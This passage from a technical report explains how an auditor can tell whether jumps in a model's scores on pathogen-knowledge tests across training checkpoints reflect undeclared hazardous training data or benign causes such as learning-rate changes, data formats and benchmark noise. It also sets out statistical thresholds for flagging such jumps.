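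Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The swings were just as visible in the model's probabilities. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them, and one further training step hardly changed the results. They suspect that general methods compete with shallow ones for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which the model uses. In a small experiment, they could steady the model's behaviour in either direction by selecting training data according to its earlier effect on this test.

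An auditor who saw such a rise and fall might suspect that the model had briefly been trained on hidden papers, but scores on ten ordinary datasets, including knowledge questions, stayed stable. Wen and colleagues designed their tests to elicit a shortcut, so a swing reflects how the model uses its knowledge and is weak evidence of how much it has. The risk of a false alarm is greater for questions that combine several facts. Given about 90 biographical details, OLMo3-32B could name the person they described about 90 per cent of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, but its accuracy on follow-up questions about that person swung between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. A capability probe of multi-step pathogen questions could behave the same way, so the auditor should also ask for each fact separately.

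### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Every training run starts from random weights and goes through its documents in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues tested how much the seed matters by comparing 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was largely stable across seeds. Average scores followed similar paths, and the main phases of learning came at similar times.

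Two of the ten largest models were exceptions, as their loss spiked and their scores fell suddenly. If a model recovered from such a spike between two checkpoints, the auditor would see a sudden gain, though the gain should also appear in the control text. The developer's training logs would normally show the spike.

Zhao and colleagues looked for tasks on which the seed matters more. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced the last attention layer and output layer of each with new random values, and trained every copy on the same mixture of 90 per cent news text and 10 per cent practice questions for MMLU. One group of copies scored near 0 per cent on MMLU because they couldn't answer in the right format, another scored 25 per cent or more, and few copies fell in between.

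The copies' loss on the exam answers, a continuous measure, also had two peaks, while their loss on the training data had only one. Most copies scored near zero with 5 per cent practice questions, and all scored around chance or better with more than 20 per cent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that many sudden breakthroughs come from a gradual change in the probability that a run succeeds. A researcher who trains one model at each size sees a jump when the runs happen to switch from failure to success.

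An auditor who trains a single reference model could make the same mistake. If the reference run happens to fail at a task and the developer's run succeeds, the difference will look like the effect of extra data. The auditor needs several reference runs to see whether the results fall into two groups. However, Zhao and colleagues' copies differed mostly in their ability to answer in the right format, which has little to do with what a model knows about any subject. Nobody has shown that the loss on technical papers splits into groups like this.

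### Telling these jumps from added documents

The speed of a gain is little help in telling the cases apart, because added documents, new attention patterns and a threshold in the mixture can all take effect within a single segment. Checking that the loss falls as question scores rise rules out most scoring artifacts, but both changes also occurred for the biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiment, which had no hidden data.

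The number of subjects that improve at once is a better sign. Learning grammar, copying and answer formats helps a model with ordinary microbiology about as much as with pathogens, so a good control text will show those gains too. Control text is much less useful for ruling out a jump caused by a threshold in the training mixture, because the model may learn the facts of just one subject when they become common enough.

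The order in which abilities appear can also provide some evidence. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that nine models from four families acquired skills in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, although the timing varied. The models learned copying early and complex reasoning late. It would be odd if a checkpoint could answer specialist pathogen questions before ordinary biology questions of the same difficulty. However, the study covered general skills, and a developer's choice of permitted texts could easily change the order in which a model learns technical subjects.

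How long a gain lasts is harder to interpret. A gain from hidden papers can fade or last, depending on how the developer supplies them, and a gain without hidden papers can also do either. Baherwani and colleagues found that their models kept the abilities they acquired, but the swings in OLMo3-32B reversed.

The most useful evidence is which facts the model has learned. A new mechanism or a richer mixture can help a model use what is in its training data, but neither can supply an arbitrary fact that the data doesn't contain. With the full declared dataset, the auditor can sort the facts in its test papers by whether they appear in that dataset. Crossing a threshold should improve the model's recall only of the facts that do, while hidden papers could improve its recall of the others too.

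This comparison works best with details that nobody could guess, such as a particular measurement or the name of a strain. A search can miss a fact that a declared document states in other words or in another language, so the auditor needs many such facts before drawing a conclusion. If the developer has described its data but not shared it, the auditor has nothing to search and can't distinguish papers that leaked through the filter and then crossed a threshold from papers that someone added on purpose.

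## Recipe changes and permitted documents that raise the scores

Developers often change how they train a model partway through a run, and some of these changes improve its predictions of pathogen papers without any undeclared data. Marin, an open project that publishes its mistakes along with its models, documented one such run. Its 8-billion-parameter model went through five phases, none planned in advance, over 12.75 trillion tokens. The team lowered the learning rate, raised it and lowered it again. It also replaced one web corpus with another and tripled the batch size. Some changes were accidents or repairs of earlier mistakes. An auditor with checkpoints from a run like this would see several jumps, none of them caused by undeclared data.

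### Lowering the learning rate

At a high learning rate, each batch moves the weights so far that they keep overshooting good values. When the developer lowers the rate, the overshooting shrinks and the loss falls quickly.

*MiniCPM* (2024), a report on a family of small language models, describes a schedule that separates the two stages by holding the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it only at the end. In a model with 36 million weights, the loss dropped steeply as soon as the rate began to fall. Spending 10 per cent of the tokens on this stage gave the full benefit, but 2.5 per cent was too little. In a run with twenty evenly spaced checkpoints, the whole drop would therefore come in the last two segments. In a larger model, the weights moved less during this stage than before it, even though the loss fell faster. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore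 a poor guide to how much the model improved.

Researchers can predict the drop fairly well. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, give the loss at step $s$ as

$$L(s) = L_0 + A S_1^{-\alpha} - C S_2$$

Here $S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, and $S_2$ grows with how far the rate has fallen and for how many steps. The other letters are constants estimated from one or two training runs. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) proposes a similar law that needs at most three runs to predict the loss under a new schedule.

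$S_2$ stays at zero while the rate is constant, so an auditor cannot estimate $C$ from the earlier checkpoints. The auditor has to estimate $C$ from another run in which the rate falls, such as one that trains a small model on the declared data, and should do so separately for the hazardous and control texts.

Averaging weights has a similar effect. Marin's team kept a running average of recent weights during training. The averaged model consistently predicted a set of web pages better than the current weights did, by about 0.015 bits per byte, although both came from the same training data. At four bytes per token, that is a difference in loss of about 0.04, which an auditor could easily mistake for the effect of hidden papers. Some developers average only at the end. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running a late training phase three times with slightly different data,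 then merging the three resulting models with equal weight. The merged model outperformed each of them. If a developer hands over nineteen ordinary checkpoints followed by one average, the last gain may come from the averaging rather than from any segment of training.

Both effects should lower the loss on the control text about as much as on the hazardous text. The gain from a lower learning rate also largely reverses if the rate goes back up. When Marin's team raised the rate tenfold over 2,000 steps, the loss jumped, then settled slightly below its level before the first reduction. The auditor can test this explanation directly by starting from the checkpoint before the reduction and lowering the rate on the old data mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a newer generation of the open OLMo models, reports that doing this regularly to track progress would have been too expensive for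 the 32-billion-weight model, so the team averaged four checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, instead. An auditor can do the same if the developer kept checkpoints that close together.

### Adding better data at the end

Developers rarely lower the learning rate without also changing the data. *MiniCPM* compares two training runs from one checkpoint of a 2.4-billion-weight model. The learning rate was lowered in both, but the first run used only ordinary pretraining data, while the second mixed in high-quality text and instruction examples. Both versions then had the same fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of instructions. The second scored 50.9 per cent on MMLU, against 44.6 for the first, and 42.3 against 27.7 on GSM8K. In a smaller model, doubling the instruction fine-tuning afterwards added almost nothing, so it mattered that the new data came while the rate was falling.

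*Olmo 3* reports the effects of individual datasets. The developers mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text and trained on the mixture while lowering the learning rate. They compared the result with a model trained the same way on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, which removes the effect of the learning rate. Multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from Reddit discussions added 3 points on MMLU. A new crawl of scientific and educational websites added about 2 points on science questions. Some of the mathematics datasets produced much larger gains, including one of 38.2 points on GSM8K, but that figure compares the model with its own earlier checkpoint, so it includes any effect of the lower learning rate.

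The whole mixture affects scores more than any of these knowledge datasets. The Olmo developers compared a mixture weighted towards question answering with one weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning. The question-answering mixture produced scores of 66.3 per cent on multiple-choice science tests and 78.1 per cent on other multiple-choice subjects, compared with 62.5 and 69.6 per cent for the other mixture. Filtering out hazardous documents lowered the multiple-choice scores of O'Brien and colleagues' models by 6 to 9 points. A developer could cause a change of similar size just by choosing a different permitted mixture.

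A realistic annealing phase can also raise biology scores. For their unfiltered model, O'Brien and colleagues chose a mixture with more scientific text than OLMo 2's because they wanted a strong result on WMDP-Bio. Scientific papers made up 22.90 per cent of the mixture's tokens, and Flan, a large collection of instructions and answers, made up another 16.87 per cent. A jump during this phase could come from the lower learning rate, the extra papers or the practice with questions, and comparing the checkpoints before and after it can't separate these effects.

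The best sign that a richer training mixture raised the scores is that the model also improves on ordinary microbiology, provided the control text comes from the same kinds of source as the hazardous text. In short experiments at Marin, adding academic papers and Wikipedia articles lowered the loss on similar text but did not improve scores on general tasks.

The auditor also needs to know how often the developer repeated each source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the composition of OLMo 2's annealing data, in which the same mathematics collection appeared once in a 50-billion-token version, twice in a 100-billion-token version and four times in a 300-billion-token version. A list of sources would look the same for all three. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came with the full training data and thousands of checkpoints, so auditors can use OLMo 2 to practise separating these effects.

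### The same papers in a different format

The loss on a text depends partly on its layout. Marin's team learned this when it doubled the length of each period of falling learning rate and tested the model on *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from many sources. The loss fell as expected on academic papers, Wikipedia and most web text, but rose markedly on Reddit posts, tweets and 4chan threads.

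The cause was that some of the test texts ended with a space, unlike the training data. The longer period at a low rate had further lowered the probability the model gave to such endings.

One token can noticeably change the average loss on a short text. If a post has 100 tokens and the loss on its final space rises from 3 to 13, the average rises by 0.10. In a paper of 10,000 tokens, the same change adds only 0.001, but papers contain many other layout tokens, such as table borders, page numbers and citation marks. If 300 of the 10,000 tokens are layout and the loss on each falls by 2, the average falls by 0.06. This is as large as the unexplained gains an auditor might be looking for, even though the model has learned nothing about pathogens.

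Large shifts also occurred when Marin's team changed its web data. The loss on one set of web pages rose sharply in the first annealing phase, then fell sharply in the second, which used web text from a different corpus. The team attributes both shifts to differences in how the corpora's makers had processed the pages, which is plausible, but it never investigated this.

A developer could cause a jump by switching to better-processed copies of papers it already had, without adding any new ones. Developers have good reasons to change the format of scientific text. Marin's team converted arXiv papers to Markdown, a simple notation for headings and tables, partly to preserve equations. The Olmo developers replaced an existing collection of academic papers with PDFs they had processed themselves, and stored the tables as HTML. According to Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, keeping some formatting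 when extracting text from web pages improved the loss on Paloma.

To check for this, the auditor can score every paper in several formats, such as plain text, Markdown and plain text without tables. A gain in knowledge should appear in all of them. The hazardous and control papers must go through the same conversion, or a change in format could affect one set more than the other. It also helps to score only the specialist words, such as receptor names, because they are the same in every format. The model may still predict them slightly better in a layout it was trained on.

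### Practice with the question format

Question scores are mostly immune to spaces and table borders, but they depend on how much practice a model has had with similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this across 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining. They then modelled accuracy $A$ as

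$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $c_e$ the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, $r$ the score from guessing, and $N$ equals 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then trained every model on the same practice data. For MMLU, the data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or 30 million tokens, repeated three times. The advantage shrank to half a point on both tests. Many older models had scored at chance level and gained more than ten points, so they apparently had knowledge that they could not express in multiple-choice format.

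The question format also explained results on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no clear advantage when they had to complete the answers, but a large one when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. Completion questions therefore give the auditor some protection from this effect.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar check on pathogen questions. They fine-tuned two finished models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after removing any that their term list flagged. The score on the robust part of WMDP-Bio rose by 1.96 points in the filtered model, from 33.87 to 35.83 per cent, and by 2.07 points in the unfiltered one, from 43.55 to 45.62. The gap between them barely changed, which is good evidence that the filtered model's low score came from missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with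 the format. The gains were probably small because both models had already trained on 8.43 billion tokens of Flan. A model without that training could gain far more when the developer first adds multiple-choice practice. The fine-tuning also lowered both models' MMLU scores by 2 to 3 points.

Models learn to use different formats at different points in training. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a training run in which a model could complete sentences with known facts by 70,000 steps, answer open questions by 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions by 99,000. It could verify whether a statement was true only much later, in a final phase of training on long texts. If a model learns the multiple-choice format between two of the auditor's checkpoints, its score on pathogen questions will jump, but so will its scores on history and law.

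The auditor can correct for this by giving every checkpoint the same practice before testing it. At 90 million tokens each, twenty checkpoints need 1.8 billion tokens, about 0.09 per cent of a run of 2 trillion. If the jump then disappears because the earlier checkpoints have caught up, the knowledge was already in them. The auditor has to remove pathogen questions from the practice set, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or the practice will add the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure.

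### False biology papers that raised scores

Scores on pathogen questions can rise even when the new documents are wrong. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on falsified papers, hoping to make the models safer, but the scores often rose. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous WMDP papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert was not meant to notice. The other changed the papers radically and constantly referred to school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing phase.

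The false papers may have slightly slowed the models' learning when they later trained on the real ones, at least on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that better guessing raised the scores. The subtler rewrites may also have left much of the true background in place, and the models could have learned some real biology from it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

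A developer who declared this safeguard and used it to make the model safer could therefore still be flagged. Permitted news stories and student essays with a lot of biological vocabulary might have a similar effect. One check is to give each checkpoint the answer options without the questions. If scores rise across checkpoints as much as they do with the questions, the model has become better at guessing. Another check is to ask for details that the false papers changed, since a model that learned from those papers should get them wrong.

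### Hazardous documents that the filter missed

Some permitted documents contain the excluded knowledge, because no filter catches everything. O'Brien and colleagues' term list caught 98.02 per cent of the hazardous documents in a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. When they added ordinary web pages to the test set, this share rose to 98.21 per cent. But they had taken those pages from documents that the term list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The test therefore does not measure how many hazardous web pages had fewer than two of the listed terms and passed through.

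A term list that misses only 2 per cent of the documents on a subject can still leave a lot of text in a large corpus. The list flagged about 34.5 million of the 410 million documents in the pretraining data. If only a tenth of these were on the subject, and the list caught 98 per cent of all such documents, it missed about 70,000. At the corpus average of roughly 1,200 tokens per document, those contain about 85 million tokens, over eight times as much as a thousand hidden papers of 10,000 tokens each. The missed documents probably contain less technical detail, since they use fewer of the listed terms.

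O'Brien and colleagues' models evidently learned little from leakage on this scale, since they scored close to chance on completion questions. A larger model might learn more from it, because larger models pick up rarer facts.

Leakage can cause a jump only if the supply of documents that the filter misses changes. A mixture with more biology could change it, but in this case the term list flagged only a slightly larger share of documents in annealing than in pretraining. A bug could have a much larger effect. The Olmo developers built a tool to remove test questions from their annealing data, and a preprocessing problem caused its first version to fail on an entire reading test. If a pathogen filter failed in the same way on one new source, all of that source's hazardous documents would enter the training data together.

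The auditor can ask what share of documents the filter removed from each source in each segment. A scientific source with almost no removals is suspicious. If the auditor has the full declared dataset, they can also search it with a different filter, because the developer's filter would miss the same documents again.

### Facts worked out from permitted text

A model may also infer a fact that none of its training documents states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

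Something similar could happen in biology, where a model that has learned how a family of proteins works can often predict what another member of the family does. The completion scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models show little sign of this. But those models were fairly small, and the term list also removed a lot of harmless biology that such predictions would need. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what a much larger model could infer from a complete collection of permitted textbooks.

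If the model infers a fact that isn't in the declared data, an auditor who sorts facts by whether they appear there would wrongly count it as evidence of hidden papers. Experts should mark in advance which answers someone could work out from general biology. If the model improves only on those, inference is a reasonable explanation, but it can't explain a gain on arbitrary details.

### What to check for each cause

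The table summarizes how an auditor can tell these causes apart. The entries on learning rates, formats and question practice have the strongest experimental support. The expected losses for false papers, leakage and inference are estimates, because no experiment has measured them between neighbouring checkpoints.

| Cause | Hazardous loss | Control loss | Question scores | Check that settles it |
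|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Falls quickly | Falls about as much | Rise modestly in many subjects | Lower the rate from the earlier checkpoint on the old mixture |
| Averaged weights | Falls by a few hundredths | Falls about as much | Rise slightly | Compare unaveraged weights from both checkpoints |
| More scientific text in annealing | Falls | Falls, most on text like the new sources | Rise in ordinary biology too | Make the same change in small models, with a web-only comparison |
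| New text format | Falls or rises | Changes alike only if the formats match | Barely change | Score the same papers in several formats |
| Practice with questions | Barely changes | Barely changes | Multiple choice rises in all subjects, completion much less | Give every checkpoint the same practice |
| False biology papers | Probably falls | May fall | Multiple choice may rise | Remove the questions and test the options alone |
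| Filter misses | Falls when more missed documents arrive | Changes little | Rise on facts in the declared data | Search the declared data with a different filter |
| Inference from permitted text | May fall slightly | May fall slightly | Rise only where the answer follows from general biology | Test arbitrary details that nobody could infer |

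## Deciding when a gain is too large

Even in an honest run, chance will produce an unexplained gain in some segments. The auditor therefore needs a threshold that gains from honest training would rarely exceed. Setting it requires the standard error of a gain, the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one. A gain divided by its standard error is its z-score. If gains are due to chance alone and errors follow the normal distribution, z exceeds 1.64 in about 1 of 20 measurements and 3 in about 1 of 740.

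### Where the noise comes from

Some noise comes from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all the questions someone could have asked on the subject. A different draw would give a different score even if the model stayed the same. For a score $p$ on $N$ right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

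A plot of scores across checkpoints doesn't show the noise that comes from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where each model always gives the same answers and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would show the same gap every time, but on another 100 questions either score could easily be five higher or lower. In the audit, a model trained only on declared data learns new facts in every segment, and some segments will happen to contain more of the facts the auditor asks about.

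A model's written answers also vary from one attempt to the next. The auditor can avoid this variation by scoring the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their completion test.

Then there is the wobble between checkpoints. The weights keep moving during training, and scores move up and down with them. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a 1-billion-weight model's score on ARC Challenge, a science test, ranged over 1.7 percentage points in its last 30 checkpoints. They define noise as the standard deviation of the scores at the final checkpoints, divided by their mean. For four tests and the four sizes of OLMo 2, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, their figures are:

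| Test | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |

The medical test is the closest to pathogen biology. Its noise is about 1 per cent of the score at every size, or about 0.3 points on a score of 30 per cent.

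The 2.3 per cent for MMLU probably comes from one or two unusual checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues recalculated the 7-billion-weight model's noise from random sets of 20 of its 30 checkpoints, the result for MMLU was within 20 per cent of the full figure only 54 per cent of the time. The result for every other individual test came that close at least 88 per cent of the time. Recovery from such a checkpoint, like recovery from a loss spike, could cause a false alarm.

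In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) tested a Hindi model with 0.6 billion weights on ten benchmarks, about once every 10 billion tokens over a whole training run. On most benchmarks, the score changed by less than one percentage point on average from one checkpoint to the next. This average slightly overstates the noise because it includes real learning. Scores on two benchmarks, one on physical common sense and one on the sentiment of film reviews, were noticeably more volatile. The film review scores even tended to fall as training went on, though the model had been more than 5 points above guessing at the first checkpoint.

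Fatimah and colleagues dropped four of the ten benchmarks because they were too noisy or tracked progress badly. An auditor could screen pathogen questions in the same way, using runs known to have no undeclared training data, but should choose the criteria carefully. One criterion Fatimah and colleagues used was the mean score divided by its standard deviation, which is very high for a test on which the model stays at chance. They kept the Hindi version of MMLU, on which the model never scored 5 points above chance.

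Finally, scores differ between honest runs that share everything except the random seed. To measure this, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with noisier scores across the final checkpoints also tended to have more noise from starting weights ($R^2$ = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect fit), from data order (0.86), and between checkpoints across the whole run (0.95).

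An auditor with a single run can tell which tests are likely to vary most between runs. But a high $R^2$ doesn't mean that the amounts of variation are equal, so the auditor still needs the reference runs. The final checkpoints may also be steadier than earlier ones if the developer has lowered the learning rate by then.

Question noise isn't a substitute for seed noise either. When Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, one test of factual questions produced more significant differences than chance in the choice of questions would predict, and HellaSwag produced fewer. Some seeds evidently lead to models with real differences in knowledge, which fits the earlier evidence that certain breakthroughs happen in only some runs.

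### A threshold for the completion questions

The completion version of WMDP-Bio has 1,076 questions. The model that O'Brien and colleagues filtered most strictly got 24.4 per cent of them right, or 263. Imagine that a developer's model has this score at one checkpoint and 30 per cent, or 323 questions, at the next, and that the auditor expected no change. The two scores have standard errors of 1.31 and 1.40 points. If the auditor treats them as independent, the standard error of the difference is

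$$\sqrt{1.31^2 + 1.40^2} \approx 1.91 \text{ points}$$

and z is 5.6 / 1.91, or about 2.9. Chance would produce a z this high about once in 580 comparisons, which sounds like strong evidence.

But the auditor runs 200 tests, one for each of two probes on each of 100 segments. If the tests are independent, an honest run has a 29 per cent chance of at least one z this high. To keep the risk of *any* false alarm in the run to 5 per cent, the auditor can divide 5 per cent by 200, which gives each test a false-alarm rate of 0.025 per cent. That requires a z of 3.48, or a gain of about 6.7 points, so the gain of 5.6 falls short.

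This adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, remains valid when the tests are correlated, as they are here because neighbouring segments share a checkpoint. The threshold rises only slowly with the number of segments:

| Segments | Tests with two probes | z needed | Smallest gain flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 3.02 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 200 | 3.48 | 6.7 points |
| 480 | 960 | 3.88 | 7.5 points |

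The last row is for a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in the 2-trillion-token run discussed earlier. Asking for this many checkpoints is well worth the higher threshold, because the gain from a short burst of hidden papers fades so quickly.

Comparing every pair of checkpoints raises the z needed to flag a gain. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that $K$ models make $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. For 100 checkpoints that is 4,950 pairs, and with two probes the z needed is about 4.4. The auditor can avoid this by deciding in advance to compare only neighbouring checkpoints.

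A threshold of 6.7 points is high. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 11.9 points above their filtered one after the whole training run, so a model would have to gain more than half that difference in a single segment to be flagged. The auditor would catch a true gain of 6.7 points only half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true gain would have to be about 8.3 points, or 70 per cent of the difference between the two models.

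More questions would help. Miller gives the number needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ between two models:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. The first z sets the false-alarm rate and the second sets the chance of detection. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions if $\omega^2$ is 1/9, the false-alarm rate is the usual 5 per cent and the chance of detection is 80 per cent. With the audit's stricter z of 3.48, it takes about 2,300. SecureBio's text-only tests have about 100 questions. On a test that short, the threshold for a model that started at 24.4 per cent would be about 23 points.

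A large test can still give noisy scores, however. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to generate a test of about 30,000 questions, and its scores varied more between checkpoints than those on a 300-question sample of an ordinary science test. An auditor who has a language model write thousands of pathogen questions should check how much the scores on them vary between checkpoints.

### Using the same data more efficiently

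The calculation so far ignores the fact that both checkpoints answered the same questions. Questions that are hard for one are usually hard for the other, so much of the noise cancels. If $b$ questions change from wrong to right and $c$ change from right to wrong, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

The standard error is smaller when fewer answers change between checkpoints. If the gain of 60 questions comes from 80 answers that went from wrong to right and 20 that went from right to wrong, the standard error is 0.9 points and z is about 6.

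Nobody has published typical values of $b$ and $c$ for neighbouring checkpoints on this test. Wang found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests. Here that would be about 1.35 points, which would lower the threshold from 6.7 to 4.7 points, and the gain of 5.6 points would exceed it. Neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than most pairs of models, so their paired standard error may be even lower.

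Averaging over several checkpoints removes some of the noise between them. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using a coding test with 500 tasks. Pairing the tasks gave a z of 1.7, and averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. A similar improvement would lower the pathogen threshold to about 2.3 points, but that is probably too optimistic. Much of the noise in the coding test must have come from variation between attempts at the same task, which the completion test doesn't have. Averaging also doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

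The checkpoints also have to be close together. If they are 100 billion tokens apart, an average over five of them covers half a trillion tokens and will blur any gain that fades quickly. The developer would do better to save a small cluster at each point, such as five checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

Another option is a change-point test, which looks for a lasting shift by comparing the average of *all* checkpoints before a given point with the average of all those after it. The auditor first subtracts the expected curve from each score. If the wobble has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent from one checkpoint to the next, the standard error for a change after checkpoint $k$ of $n$ is

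$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{n-k}}$$

The difference between two single checkpoints has a standard error of 1.41$\sigma$. The difference between the average of ten checkpoints before a change and the average of ten after it has a standard error of 0.45$\sigma$. The auditor doesn't know where the change is, so they have to test every position and correct for the number of tests. This method works well for a steady supply of hidden papers that starts partway through the run, but it is poor at finding a short burst. It is also very sensitive to errors in the expected curve. If the auditor slightly underestimates how fast the model should improve, the error accumulates and looks like a shift.

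#### Questions that belong together

All these savings assume that the questions are independent, but several may be about the same virus or come from the same paper. A model that learns one new thing about influenza might get four more answers right. Miller shows how to correct for such groups with a clustered standard error. This was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.88 times on a mathematics test with every problem translated into several languages, and only 1.10 times on another reading test.

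For groups of $m$ questions whose results correlate at $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With five questions per virus and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.48, which raises the paired threshold from 4.7 points to 7.0 and cancels the whole benefit of pairing. Wang did not apply this correction, so the rule of thumb above sets the threshold too low for a test with many related questions. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate paired and clustered errors, but the auditor has to specify which questions belong together.

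### A threshold for the loss

An auditor can set a much finer threshold using loss than using accuracy. When Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answer, measured in bits per byte, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC Challenge. Signal here is the spread between models trained on different corpora, which is close to what an auditor wants to detect. The ratio fell slightly on a few tests, including one of reading and arithmetic, where it went from 11.5 to 9.9.

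For the private pathogen papers, the sample size is the number of papers, because the tokens within one paper are far from independent. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 hazardous papers and 1,000 control papers, and the change in loss on specialist words varies between papers with a standard deviation of 0.20. The average change in each set then has a standard error of 0.20 / √1,000, or 0.0063, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.009. At a z of 3.48, the threshold would be about 0.03.

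That covers only the choice of papers. The wobble and the uncertainty in the expected curve have to be added:

$$SE_{total} = \sqrt{SE_{papers}^2 + SE_{wobble}^2 + SE_{expected}^2}$$

Including 0.006 for the wobble and 0.010 for the expected curve brings the total to 0.015 and raises the threshold to about 0.05. All the inputs are invented. Ten times as many papers would lower the threshold only to about 0.04. Beyond a certain point, extra reference runs help the auditor more than extra papers because the runs reduce the uncertainty in the expected curve.

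Errors that consistently push an estimate in one direction don't belong in this formula. In an earlier example, two ways of estimating the expected fall in loss gave 0.022 and 0.04, and no z-score accounts for that disagreement. The cautious choice is to flag a segment only if the gain exceeds the threshold under both estimates.

### Setting the threshold before looking

The auditor should fix the paper list, the main measure, the threshold, the number of tests and the direction of the change before opening the checkpoints.

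Kaplan's design for measuring whether faster ways of running a model harm its output would suit the audit well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts the design and lists its main parts, including a comparison of two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and known positive controls, which should show one. In the pathogen audit, an honest run would take the place of the same-model comparison, and the positive control would be a run to which the auditor had added a known quantity of papers. If the procedure flags the honest run or fails to flag the run with added papers, it is faulty.

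Such checks are necessary because calculated standard errors are often too small. The same paper cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines understate them by 40 to 60 per cent. If the auditor's standard errors were half what they should be, a reported z of 3.48 should be 1.74, and an honest run with 200 tests would produce about eight false alarms. Unusual checkpoints make this worse, because a threshold this high depends on how often the rarest errors occur, which the normal distribution predicts least reliably.

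The auditor can avoid these assumptions by using honest runs to set the threshold. The auditor applies the full procedure to each run, records the largest gain in it, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5 per cent of these gains exceed. This accounts for the number of tests and any correlation between them. It also accounts for recipe changes if the honest runs include enough of them.

Finding enough runs is difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, the auditor needs 59 honest runs with no false alarms. Heineman and colleagues have published their 20 runs, with benchmark scores for about 3,200 checkpoints. If the procedure flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. All 20 runs used the same data mixture, so the auditor would learn little from them about false alarms caused by an unusual mixture.

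Clearing a developer requires a separate rule, because a gain below the threshold doesn't prove there was no gain. In Kaplan's design, the auditor also decides in advance what size of gain would matter, say 3 points, and clears the segment only if the data rule out anything larger. With a measured gain of 2 points and a standard error of 1.35, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is 4.2 points, so the auditor can neither flag the segment nor clear it. Many segments will probably end up in this position.

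### How many flags would be correct

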